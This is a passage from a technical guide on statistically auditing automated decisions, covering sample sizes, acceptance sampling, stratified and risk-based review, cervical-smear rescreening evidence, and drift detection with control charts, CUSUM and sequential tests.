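For a sample of 900 cases out of 90,000, the correction factor is 0.995, and the operator can ignore it. *Governance by Evidence* applied the correction to its sample of 1,000 publications out of 19,405, but even there it reduces the largest possible margin of error only from 3.10 to 3.02 percentage points. When the sample is half the population, the factor is 0.71.

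The correction matters for small groups. Suppose a rare type of application produces 500 automated cases a week, five of them wrong. Under the standard formula, a 95% chance of finding an error requires 299 reviews. The exact figure, from the hypergeometric distribution, is 225, because the pool shrinks as cases are reviewed. That is still 45% of the group. A 1% audit spread evenly over all automated cases would include about five of these applications, so it would have little chance of detecting a problem confined to them.

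### Acceptance sampling in industry

Manufacturers have used this kind of test for about a century to decide whether to accept a delivery of parts. The buyer inspects a random sample of $n$ parts from a lot and accepts the lot if no more than $c$ are defective. The producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a good lot, and the consumer's risk is the chance that the buyer accepts a bad one. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on the method, gives their standard values as 5% and 10% respectively. In the running example, a consumer's risk of 10% means 90% power, and telling a 1% error rate from a 2% rate then takes nearly 1,200 cases instead of about 800.

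The operating characteristic curve shows the chance of acceptance at every possible error rate. For the weekly audit of 900 cases, where the operator accepts up to 14 errors, the chance of acceptance is 96% at an error rate of 1%, 62% at 1.5%, 21% at 2% and less than 1% at 3%. This audit would therefore miss a rise to 1.5% more often than not.

A steeper curve separates good lots from bad ones more sharply but requires a larger sample. In one example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a buyer with a lot of 500 parts wants to accept it if 5% are defective and usually reject it if 15% are. A sample of 51 is enough, but if the buyer wants the same protection against a defect rate of 8%, the sample rises to 226, nearly half the lot.

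The buyer can save some work by sampling in two stages. For a lot of 1,000, the chapter compares a single sample of 134 parts with a plan that starts with 88. The buyer accepts the lot if the 88 contain at most one defective part and rejects it if they contain four or more. With two or three, the buyer inspects another 88 and accepts the lot if the two samples together contain at most four defective parts. Both plans accept a lot with 5% defective parts about 8% of the time. When only 1% of the parts are defective, the two-stage plan needs about 106 inspections on average. The same approach would suit an audit with quick reviews, but it saves little if the second batch of results takes weeks to arrive.

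Some manufacturers inspect every remaining part in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones. This limits the average share of defects that get through, whatever the quality of the incoming parts. Doing the same for automated decisions would be expensive. Even if the machine were working normally, the 900-case audit would raise a false alarm in about 4% of weeks, and each alarm would send the other 89,100 cases to reviewers. With the audit included, that averages about 4,500 reviews a week, five times the audit alone. An operator who plans to respond to alarms this way should budget for the extra reviews, or follow an alarm with a larger sample before reviewing everything.

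*TensorBound* (2026), a study of bugs in the software that runs AI models, used an acceptance rule to check its screening of bug records. Two people independently reviewed 600 records that the screening had excluded. If at most 21 turned out to be relevant bugs, the study could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the exclusions were right. The limit was 3.5% of the sample, rather than 5%, because a sample can have a lower error rate than the full set of exclusions by chance. The reviewers found four relevant bugs.

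### The tolerable rate in financial auditing

Financial auditors face a similar problem when they test whether a company follows its own controls, such as requiring a manager to approve each payment. Under *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, the auditor first sets a tolerable rate. This is the highest rate of deviations at which the auditor could still rely on the control as planned. It might be 5% if the auditor intends to rely heavily on the control, or 10% or more if other tests will back it up.

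The standard gives an example with a tolerable rate of 5% and a sample of 60. If there are no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. This fits the rule of three, since 3/60 is 5%. If there are two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%, because a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer deviations about 42% of the time if the true rate were 5%. An operator who only compares the observed error rate with the limit would miss this risk.

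AS 2315 also treats the two kinds of mistake differently. If a sample makes a control look worse than it is, the auditor usually does more work and discovers the mistake, so what is lost is mainly time. If the sample makes the control look better than it is, the auditor has no reason to look again. Similarly, a router's false alarm leads to more reviews, which would show that the machine is fine, while a missed rise in errors leaves the machine running. This is a good reason to ask for more than 80% power where errors do serious harm, even if it means more false alarms.

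### What each audit rate buys

Auditing more cases can reduce total human work. Deng simulated a fraud system that was allowed to automate decisions only where audit results supported it. On a set of e-commerce payments, with results arriving after three days, people reviewed 27.0% of all payments at an audit rate of 5%. At 10%, they reviewed only 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed the system to automate more. Their share then rose to 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%, as the audits took up more of the analysts' time. The best rate differed between data sets, so 10% is not a general recommendation.

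The table applies this section's calculations to the system with 90,000 automated cases a week and a normal error rate of 1%. It assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and take six minutes per case, so the 10,000 deferred cases take 1,000 hours a week. The alarm levels keep the risk of a false alarm at 5% or less each week. Moving from a 1% to a 10% audit adds 810 hours a week and lowers the smallest error rate that the alarm reliably catches from 2.0% to only 1.3%, though it also makes rare kinds of error ten times easier to find. With a 0.1% audit, the error rate would have to reach 6% before the weekly alarm became reliable. An operator could combine ten weeks of results from this audit to get the 900 cases that a 1% audit reviews in one week, but a rise in errors could then go unnoticed for most of that time.

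| Audit rate | Cases reviewed a week | Error rate with a 95% chance of appearing in the sample | Errors that trigger the alarm | Error rate that triggers the alarm 80% of the time | Reviewer hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 3.3% | 4 | 6.0% | 9 |
| 0.5% | 450 | 0.66% | 9 | 2.5% | 45 |
| 1% | 900 | 0.33% | 15 | 2.0% | 90 |
| 2% | 1,800 | 0.17% | 26 | 1.7% | 180 |
| 5% | 4,500 | 0.07% | 57 | 1.4% | 450 |
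| 10% | 9,000 | 0.03% | 107 | 1.3% | 900 |

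## Finding errors concentrated in a small group of cases

An audit large enough to estimate the overall error rate can still fail to reveal that the machine is failing on one kind of case. Suppose 450 of the 90,000 automated cases each week, or 0.5%, are invoices in a new layout, and the machine misreads 40% of them. This causes 180 wrong decisions a week but raises the overall error rate only from 1% to about 1.2%. In about 87% of weeks, the audit of 900 cases would find fewer than the 15 errors needed to trigger its alarm.

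The misread invoices make up 0.2% of all automated cases, so a random audit of 1,000 cases has an 86% chance ($1-0.998^{1000}$) of including at least one, but only a 32% chance of including three or more. Reviewers would also find about ten unrelated errors in the same sample, and a single misread invoice would look like another of them.

The operator can improve these odds without reviewing more cases by recording the type of case and likely cause of each error and keeping the records from week to week. After four audits of 1,000 cases, the chance of having found at least three misread invoices is 99%. The operator can also follow up a single error by pulling 30 more invoices in the same layout. If the machine misreads 40% of invoices in that layout, about 12 of the 30 will be wrong, whereas at the normal error rate most likely none would be. The operator could run the same search after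 a supplier complains.

### Sampling each group separately

If the operator already suspects that errors are concentrated in one group, it can divide the automated cases into groups and take a random sample from each. This is called stratified sampling, and it lets the operator review a larger share of the cases in a small group than in the others.

A simple random sample of 1,000 cases would include about five of the new invoices. If two of the five were wrong, the error rate for the group could be from 5% to 85%. Suppose the operator instead draws 100 of the 450 invoices and 900 of the other 89,550 cases. Reviewers should then find about 40 errors among the invoices and about nine among the rest. Finding 40 errors in 100 invoices would put the group's error rate between roughly 30% and 50%.

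The raw total of 49 errors in 1,000 cases suggests an error rate of 4.9%, about four times the true rate, because the sample contains far too many invoices. The remedy is the weighting that corrected for weekday and weekend cases, which statisticians call inverse-probability weighting. Each invoice had a chance of 100/450, so an error there counts as 4.5 errors. Each of the other cases had a chance of 900/89,550, so an error there counts as 99.5. The estimated number of errors is

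$$\hat{E} = 40 \times 4.5 + 9 \times 99.5 = 1{,}075.5$$

Dividing by 90,000 gives 1.195%, which is the true rate in this example. Estimates from real samples vary around the true rate but equal it on average. A wrong decision with selection chance $\pi$ adds $1/\pi$ to the estimated number of errors if it is drawn and nothing if it isn't, so its average contribution is $\pi \times 1/\pi = 1$. Adding these average contributions over all the wrong decisions gives the true number of errors.

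Sampling invoices more heavily doesn't make the overall estimate less precise here. Its margin of error is about 0.65 percentage points, compared with 0.67 for a simple random sample of 1,000.

Stratified sampling works only for groups the operator can identify before anyone reviews the cases. If nobody has recorded the layout of each invoice, the operator cannot sample by layout. The number of groups also grows quickly when characteristics are combined. Twenty document types in ten regions make 200 groups, so 1,000 reviews spread evenly would give each group only five.

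### Sampling by predicted risk

An operator with no particular group in mind may still have a model that predicts which automated decisions are likely to be wrong. The operator can then give riskier cases a higher chance of being selected for review, as some online platforms do. Suppose the model flags 9,000 of the 90,000 cases as high-risk. The machine is wrong on 5.5% of those cases and on 0.5% of the other 81,000, for a total of 900 errors. The table compares three ways to allocate 1,000 reviews.

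| High-risk cases reviewed | Other cases reviewed | Errors found, on average | Margin of error for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 (simple random sample) | About 900 | 10 | 0.62 points |
| 264 | 736 | 18 | 0.53 points |
| 900 | 100 | 50 | 1.25 points |

The middle row divides the reviews among the groups in proportion to $N\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $N$ is the number of cases in a group and $p$ is its error rate. This is a standard rule for estimating the overall error rate as precisely as possible. The operator has to guess $p$ in advance, but even a rough guess usually helps. In this example, the rule finds nearly twice as many errors as a simple random sample and also gives a better estimate.

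The sample in the last row contains five times as many errors as the simple random sample, but it gives an imprecise estimate of the overall error rate. Each error found among the 100 low-risk cases counts as 810 errors in the estimate. In about 61% of weeks, reviewers would find no errors among those cases, and the estimate would be around 0.55%. If they found one, the estimate would be about 1.45%. The average over many weeks would be right, but the operator couldn't learn much about the overall rate from any one week.

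The weights depend on each case's chance of selection, which the operator sets. The estimate therefore stays unbiased even if the risk model is bad, as long as every case has some chance of being selected.

A bad risk model also sends reviewers to the wrong cases. The new invoices could easily get a low risk score, since the machine reads them with high confidence and nobody has yet recorded an error on one. If the operator then trains the risk model on audit results, the score may stay low because so few of these invoices reach a reviewer. Saketos and colleagues found much the same problem in deferral.

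Targeted review finds the errors that someone thought to look for, or that resemble earlier ones, so some cases have to be sampled regardless of predicted risk. Moving reviews from random to targeted selection makes errors outside the targets harder to find. If the operator uses half of its 1,000 reviews on targets that don't include the new invoices, the remaining 500 random reviews have a 63% chance of including at least one misread invoice, and only an 8% chance of including three or more.

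### The 10% rule for cervical smears

Laboratories that read cervical smears have used both kinds of review. A screener checks each slide for abnormal cells and passes suspicious slides to a pathologist. Most slides the screener calls negative get no second look, so a missed abnormality resembles a machine's confident mistake. The comparison is limited because most of the evidence concerns human screeners, whose mistakes come partly from fatigue and inattention.

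US federal rules require laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the cervical smears that their screeners call negative. The sample must include both random slides and slides from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Laboratories must finish rescreening these slides before reporting the results, and the screeners shouldn't know which slides will be chosen.

*Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997), from the US public health agency CDC, explains that focused review is useful for finding problem areas, such as a particular member of staff, but that only random rescreening can measure a laboratory's false negative rate. This rate is the share of abnormal slides that the laboratory called negative. In the paper's example, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, and rescreening the other 980 finds five more. The laboratory missed five of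 25 abnormal slides, a false negative rate of 20%, although only 0.5% of its negative results were wrong.

In 1993, inspectors found substantial deficiencies in the smear laboratory of a Rhode Island hospital. The hospital then had almost 30,000 slides reviewed, and the laboratory had been right on 99.4% of them. According to CDC, rescreening usually confirms more than 99% of negative smears, so an overall figure of 99.4% would hardly distinguish a deficient laboratory from a good one. The agency suggests looking for clusters of errors instead, since errors may be associated with one screener or pathologist, or with a few clinics that see high-risk patients.

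Federal inspections at the time used a form of stratified sampling to look for such clusters. Inspectors drew slides at random but included work by every screener and pathologist. They reviewed at least 0.1% of the laboratory's annual volume, and never fewer than 100 slides. In a laboratory with 20 readers, that minimum would give only five slides per reader. Five slides are enough to catch someone who is wrong most of the time, but not someone who misses one abnormality in five.

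Mixing random and targeted samples can make error rates misleading. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* gives published rates ranging from less than 1% to 93%, partly because some studies drew slides only from high-risk patients or from women who later developed disease, and others defined errors differently. One state laboratory found errors in 0.7% of a random sample of negative smears, 1.5% of negative smears from a high-risk population, and 13.6% of earlier negative smears from women later diagnosed with high-grade disease or cancer. Using the last figure as the laboratory's error rate would overstate it about twentyfold.

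### Random against targeted rescreening

*Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998) tested a simple way to choose which smears to rescreen. The laboratory received smears from 11 clinical sources, and the share with precancerous changes or cancer ranged from 0% to 43% by source. It rescreened every negative smear from sources where more than 20% of results were abnormal, and 5% of the negative smears from the other sources. The false negative fraction was 5.9% in the targeted groups, compared with 3% when the laboratory rescreened a random 10% of all negative smears.

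This design could also support an overall estimate if the laboratory drew the 5% at random. Each error from a low-risk source would then count as 20, and each error from a high-risk source as one. Without those weights, the 5.9% describes only the slides the laboratory chose to review.

A later study found a much larger difference by using a laboratory test to choose the slides. Sturgis, Schaaf and Tickman (2013), in *Focused rescreening of NILM Pap slides from women ≥30 years of age*, selected 386 negative slides from women who had tested positive for high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. Rescreening upgraded 11 of them (2.9%) to a low-grade lesion or worse, compared with 52 of 20,580 slides (0.3%) in routine quality control. Including upgrades to atypical cells, the rates were 12.9% and 2.1%.

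Two biases affect this comparison, probably in opposite directions. The reviewers knew that the 386 women had tested positive for HPV, which may have made them search harder or call borderline cells abnormal. Sturgis and colleagues acknowledge this problem. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* cites evidence that ordinary rescreening catches only 30% of slides with atypical or worse cells, so a harder search could make a big difference. The routine group, meanwhile, included slides selected by a machine and slides from patients with a history of risk, so a purely random sample would probably have had a rate below 0.3%.

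The higher yield also doesn't prove that screeners did worse on the targeted slides. Suppose they miss 20% of abnormal slides everywhere. At a clinic where 20% of slides are abnormal, 4.8% of the negative results will be wrong. At a clinic where 2% are abnormal, only 0.4% will be. A review of the first clinic's negative slides would find about twelve times as many errors per slide, even though the screeners are equally good at both. Similarly, an operator who finds a high error rate in one group of automated cases needs to determine, before retraining the machine, whether it handles that group badly or the group just contains more of the cases that are hard for it in any group.

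Targeted review can find more errors than random review and still miss most of them. *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008) tested three methods on 6,135 smears over a year. Random review of 10% of the negative smears found seven errors, and review based on clinical risk found 32. A quick look at every smear before the normal screening found 132. The quick look took as long as the risk-based review and twice as long as the random review.

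The random review covered a tenth of the negative smears, so the seven errors it found still give an estimate of about 70 errors in total, with a 95% range from about 28 to 144.

Other studies support reviewing every case briefly to find errors. Arbyn and Schenck, in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, combined 14 studies of rapid review, a brief second look at slides already called negative. They calculated that rapid review of all these slides would find 4.7 times as many additional abnormal slides as full rescreening of a random 10%. By 1999, every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England were using rapid review, according to *Technological advances*.

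However, a quick look may miss serious errors. *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses* (Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues, 2008) reported results for rapid and full rescreening on the same set of 3,067 negative slides from São Paulo. Rapid rescreening of all the slides found five high-grade lesions. Full rescreening of just 370 found four, which would suggest about 33 in the whole set. These counts are tiny and the study's tables conflict on the final diagnoses, so they only hint that rapid rescreening missed most of the high-grade lesions. Utagawa and colleagues preferred rapid rescreening because it found more abnormalities overall.

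### What automated slide readers missed

Machines were first used in this work to choose slides for human review. The AutoPap 300 QC gave each negative slide a score for how likely it was to be abnormal, and laboratories could send the highest-scoring tenth to a person. *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials* (Patten, Lee and colleagues, 1997) tested it on 14,914 negative slides at six centres. Human screeners rescreened every slide, which made it possible to count errors in the slides the machine had not selected as well.

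The top tenth contained three to five times as many errors as a random tenth, but only 35% of all the errors and 52% of those involving low-grade lesions or worse. A laboratory that reviewed only the machine's choices would have missed about two-thirds of the known errors and had no data to show it. Patten worked for the machine's maker. *Clinical Experience and Sensitivity of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (Hong, Park and colleagues, 1998), a smaller study from a Korean hospital, reported a better result, with 23 of 37 errors in the machine's top tenth and 14 outside it.

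The gains in everyday use are harder to judge. *Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears* (Marshall, 1999) compared six months in which a laboratory chose slides for rescreening by AutoPap and patient risk with the previous year, when it chose them at random and by patient risk. After adjusting for volume, detection rose 2.3-fold for atypical cells, 2.8-fold for low-grade lesions and 5.6-fold for high-grade lesions. But under the new method the laboratory rescreened about a quarter of negative slides (7,965 of 31,240) rather than a tenth. If the adjustment covered only the number of slides received, the extra reviewing could explain most of the first two gains. The increase for high-grade lesions is better evidence that the machine helped.

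A later version of the system, FocalPoint, could also mark up to a quarter of slides "no further review", which let a laboratory report them as negative without anyone looking at them. *MAVARIC*, by Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011), tested this in a randomised trial of smear reading in Manchester. People also read the slides, so the trial provides direct evidence about a machine's mistakes on cases it would have decided alone.

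The machine cleared 4,569 of 20,882 slides, or 21.9%. Ten of the cleared slides, an error rate of about 0.2%, came from women who turned out to have disease that needed treatment, including four with the most serious grades. These ten cases were 3.1% of all such disease found in the group. The trial's rapid human review of the cleared slides missed all four of the most serious cases.

Eight of the ten known errors came from fewer than a fifth of the cleared slides. The 3,740 routine screening samples included two errors, a rate of 0.05%, while the remaining 829 slides included eight, a rate of nearly 1%. The trial had added slides from clinics that investigate abnormal results, so disease was probably much more common in the smaller group. With only ten errors, the exact ratio is uncertain, but a laboratory could act on the pattern by letting the machine clear only routine slides. Kitchener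 and colleagues calculated that this would have missed less than 1% of the disease, and they judged the feature reliable. The national screening programme then approved it, according to LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*.

Even this trial could have missed some errors. Doctors examined only women whom they had referred after an abnormal reading or test, and 4,452 of the 4,569 women with cleared slides were not referred. If the machine and the human readers both overlooked a lesion, the trial didn't count it.

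## Detecting drift over time

An audit describes the machine at the time of the sampled decisions. The machine's accuracy can fall afterwards because suppliers redesign their invoices, fraudsters change tactics or a software update introduces a fault. Drift is a change over time in the cases or in the machine's accuracy on them. The router may not react to drift, because confidence can stay high while accuracy falls. The audit therefore has to continue for as long as the machine makes decisions.

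Many operators have no plan for detecting drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Monitoring can also be too slow to help much. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes German hospitals whose results the authorities assess once a year, so up to a year and a half can pass between a treatment and any intervention. If the error rate on the 90,000 automated cases a week in the running example jumped from 1% to 3%, an operator who took a year and a half to respond would let through about 140,000 extra wrong decisions.

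### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Every new test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%, even if the machine never changes.

The same thing happens when an operator keeps retesting overlapping data. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated what it calls the standard industry practice of rerunning a 5% significance test on the most recent results whenever a new one arrives. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. In streams that did change, 16 of 60 detections came before the change.

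The operator could divide the 5% among all the planned tests. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that this controls false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect, because it ignores how much data successive tests share.

For a test that runs indefinitely, it is more useful to know how long the operator will wait for an alarm. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a textbook appendix on statistical process control, gives two average run lengths. If $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm at each look and $\beta$ is the chance that a look misses a real change, then

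$$\text{ARL}_0 = \frac{1}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{ARL}_1 = \frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

$\text{ARL}_0$ is the average number of looks until a false alarm, and $\text{ARL}_1$ is the average number needed to detect a change. The operator wants a high $\text{ARL}_0$ and a low $\text{ARL}_1$, but for a given sample size, improving one worsens the other.

### A control chart for the weekly audit

A control chart plots the result of each sample in order, with a centre line at the normal level and limits on either side. According to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, American practice usually puts the limits three standard deviations from the centre. For an error rate $p_0$ and $n$ audits per sample, the limits are

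$$p_0 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

If the operator can do only 300 audits a week and the normal error rate is 1%, the upper limit is 2.7%, or 8.2 errors, so nine errors trigger the alarm. Chance alone produces nine or more errors in about 0.38% of weeks. Because counts of rare errors are skewed, this is higher than the 0.14% expected under a normal distribution. NIST gives a more extreme example, in which the expected count is 0.8 and the risk of a false alarm is 0.9%. The operator can avoid this problem by using the actual distribution of the counts to set the alarm level.

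With the alarm set at eight errors a week, the chance of a false alarm in any week is 1.19%, or about one every 84 weeks, using the Poisson distribution with a mean of three. If the error rate jumps to 3%, reviewers should find about nine errors a week, and the chance of finding at least eight is 68%. Detection then takes about 1.5 weeks on average. The machine makes 1,800 extra wrong decisions in each of those weeks, or about 2,700 before the alarm.

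That figure holds only if reviewers finish each week's sample by the end of the week. If they take two weeks longer, another 3,600 wrong decisions get through. Tripling the audit to 900 cases, with an alarm at 17 errors, keeps false alarms about as rare and almost always catches the jump in the first week. The weekly schedule then causes nearly all the remaining delay, so the operator would gain more from checking results daily than from auditing more cases.

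The chart also treats each week separately. Three weeks in a row with six errors each would trigger no alarm, although at the normal error rate, three weeks would produce 18 or more errors only about 0.5% of the time. NIST advises looking for patterns like this as well as for points outside the limits, but each extra rule adds false alarms.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence from one case to the next. Hospitals use it to monitor the results of surgery. In the version that Hubig and colleagues use, a score starts at zero and changes after each reviewed case:

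$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + W_t)$$

$$W_t = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} & \text{if the decision was right} \\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{p_1}{p_0} & \text{if it was wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_0$ is the normal error rate and $p_1$ is the lowest rate the operator considers unacceptable. With $p_0$ at 1% and $p_1$ at 2%, each error adds 0.693 to the score and each correct decision subtracts 0.0102, so about 68 correct decisions cancel one error. The score never drops below zero, so a long period with few errors can't hide a later rise.

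The alarm sounds when the score passes a limit. Hubig and colleagues know of no formula that gives the right limit for their charts, so they find it by simulation. They generate many streams of cases at the normal error rate, record the highest score in each, and set the limit so that only the desired share of streams exceeds it.

In the running example, a limit of about 4.2 gives a false alarm roughly every 84 weeks, the same as the weekly chart. The table compares the two methods for different jumps in the error rate. The CUSUM figures are approximate and assume the score is at zero when the rate rises.

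| New error rate | Weeks to detect, weekly chart | Extra wrong decisions | Weeks to detect, CUSUM | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 11.5 | 5,200 | 8.0 | 3,600 |
| 2% | 3.9 | 3,500 | 2.9 | 2,600 |
| 3% | 1.5 | 2,700 | 1.2 | 2,200 |

CUSUM detects the jump sooner in every row, partly because it updates after each case instead of waiting for the end of the week. With either method, the smallest jump does the most damage before the alarm because it goes undetected for much longer.

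*KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing clinical risk models, tested a CUSUM at different alarm limits, running it 48 times at each limit on data with a change added partway through. At the lowest limit, the CUSUM caught the change in 41 runs and gave a false alarm about every 10 time windows. Doubling that limit reduced false alarms to about one every 52 windows, but the CUSUM caught the change in 38 runs, and its average delay in catching it rose from 1.5 to 2.9 windows, counting only the runs where it did.

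Adjusting the limit cannot make up for having too few cases. The smallest hospitals in Hubig and colleagues' simulations had seven relevant patients a year, and most of their charts failed to detect a real deterioration within the year. An operator with a rare type of case has the same problem.

Separate charts for each group can be worthwhile when each group has enough cases. In Li's simulations, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild fault confined to one topic, but separate monitors did. However, an operator running 20 charts, each averaging one false alarm every 84 weeks, should expect a false alarm about every four weeks. Reducing that rate requires a higher limit on each chart, which slows detection.

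Hospital charts often adjust the weights for each patient's risk, so that a surgeon who takes sicker patients doesn't set off the alarm. An operator should be careful about copying this, because if harder cases start to arrive and the machine gets more of them wrong, the added errors do real harm even though the machine hasn't changed.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

A CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Some sequential tests instead limit the chance of ever raising one, no matter how often the operator checks the results.

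One such test works like a series of bets. The operator starts with a score of 1, doubles it after each error and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 after each right decision. If the true error rate is 1% or less, the score doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An operator who raises the alarm at 20 can therefore check the score after every case for years, and the total risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

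This test is slow to detect a rise in errors after a long period of good performance. With 300 audits a week, the score takes about 2.8 weeks to reach 20 if the error rate is 2% from the start. If the rate rises to 2% only after a year at 1%, detection takes about 44 weeks, because the score has shrunk so much during that year. The logarithm of this score changes exactly as the CUSUM does, except that it has no floor at zero. The floor makes CUSUM quicker, but CUSUM lacks the lifetime guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another solution, which is to start a new test at every point in time and sound the alarm when any of them does. That guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms, although one will come eventually.

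Podkopaev and Ramdas's own test allows for uncertainty about the normal error rate too. It computes an upper bound $U_0$ on the original error rate and a lower bound $L_t$ on the rate since monitoring began, and updates $L_t$ as labels arrive. The alarm sounds when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase the operator will tolerate. The limit on false alarms holds however the cases change over time.

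Machine-made labels can speed up this kind of test if human labels correct them. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined one true label at each step with 15 cases labelled by a second model. They used the true labels to estimate how far that model's answers were off on average. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for true labels alone, a modest gain that required no extra human labels.

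### When the reviewers change

If the audit starts to find more errors, the machine may have got worse or the reviewers may have become stricter. Li studied this problem using an AI model as the reviewer. Li's solution was to keep a fixed set of cases with human answers and have the current reviewer score some of them at regular intervals. Since those cases never change, any shift in their scores must come from the reviewer. When Li swapped one version of the reviewing model for another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under review. An operator with human reviewers could similarly mix old cases with agreed answers into the queue.

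Fixed cases can't show how well reviewers handle new kinds of case. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends using fixed cases alongside clinicians' reviews of fresh ones. It also proposes applying CUSUM charts and sequential tests to the rate at which clinicians disagree with an AI judge in random audits.

### Why inputs and confidence scores cannot replace labels

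Inputs and confidence scores are available immediately for every case, while labels are slow and expensive to obtain. But monitoring only inputs and scores can miss drift. A type of payment that was honest last month may be fraudulent this month, and the machine will judge it wrongly even though the amounts, merchants and confidence scores are the same as before.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a general version of this. More unlabelled cases give a more precise picture of the inputs but can't show how the right answers have changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that no method of estimating accuracy without labels works for every kind of change. Such methods can work under an added assumption, for example that the mix of cases has changed but the right answer to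 any given case has not. The operator needs labels to check such an assumption.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) offers one of the main alternatives, a monitor that estimates the machine's errors and raises an alarm when the estimates rise significantly. The method depends on those estimates staying accurate after the drift. In Zhang and colleagues' image test, a different label-free monitor never raised an alarm during the test period, even though the error rate had passed the limit.

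Monitoring inputs can also raise alarms about harmless changes. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered two classifiers' internal representations of chest X-rays without changing the classifiers' outputs. A monitor tracking the representations raised an alarm in all six tests, while one tracking the outputs raised none. Output signals were also better at predicting how much the models' probability estimates would worsen when the images themselves changed.

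People can't reliably judge by eye which changes matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a classifier on clean images of handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Shifting the digits looked like the mildest distortion, but it was the only one that consistently reduced accuracy.

Watching inputs is still a worthwhile addition to the audit. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* studied X-rays from the period when COVID-19 appeared and found that monitoring performance alone was a poor way to detect changes in the data. In the running example, a sudden increase in invoices with an unfamiliar layout would be a good reason to audit more of them straight away. The labels would then show whether the machine was misreading them.

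### How old the evidence can be

All of these methods use decisions the machine has already made. Evidence age is the time between when the machine makes a decision and when the operator uses the result of auditing it. If results take two weeks to arrive, even a perfect audit describes the machine as it was two weeks ago.

Deng's proof that identical records can be consistent with very different error rates also applies to changes too recent to show up in any audit result, such as a fraud scheme that started this morning. Having more old audits doesn't help. To certify the current error rate, the operator has to assume some limit on how fast it can change.

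Deng turns this assumption into an allowance. The operator declares the most that the error rate could rise per period, $L$, and multiplies it by the average evidence age, $\bar a$. The machine may decide a group of cases only if

$$U + L\bar a \leq \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate and $U$ is an upper bound from the audit. With $k$ errors in $n$ audits and $q = k/n$, $U$ is the largest $p$ that satisfies

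$$n\left[q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right] = \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a wrong permission. Deng divides the total risk among all the thresholds, actions and periods that the rule tests, so repeated checks don't inflate it.

Pooling more periods gives a tighter bound but makes the evidence older. If results arrive after $d$ periods and the operator pools $w$ of them, the average age is about $d + (w-1)/2$. Suppose that in the running example the limit is 2%, results arrive after two weeks and the allowance is 0.05 percentage points a week. If 1% of the audited decisions are wrong and $\delta$ is 5% for a single test, the bound plus the allowance comes to 1.97% when the operator pools five weeks. Ten weeks gives 1.84%, and 20 weeks gives 1.92% because the extra age outweighs the extra data. If the allowance were twice as large, all three totals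 would exceed 2% and the machine would lose its permission. The operator has to choose the number of weeks before seeing the errors, or it could pick whichever period looks best.

The full rule draws random audits at a constant rate and tests each candidate fraud-score threshold using only the results that have arrived. It then picks the highest approval threshold and the lowest blocking threshold that pass, and sends cases that fall between them to analysts. If no approval threshold passes, the system approves nothing automatically, and the same applies to blocking. If the approval and blocking regions overlap, only automatic approval stays on.

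In one example from the study, the rule used 6,643 audits, which had found 85 errors and were about 15 days old on average. The upper bound on the error rate was 1.906%, which was 0.094 percentage points below the 2% limit. The allowance for drift was zero, so the rule permitted automatic approval. An allowance of 0.01 points a day would have added 0.15 points to the bound and blocked automatic approval at that threshold. In the period that followed, 1.48% of the automatic approvals were found to be fraudulent.

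### What Deng's simulations found

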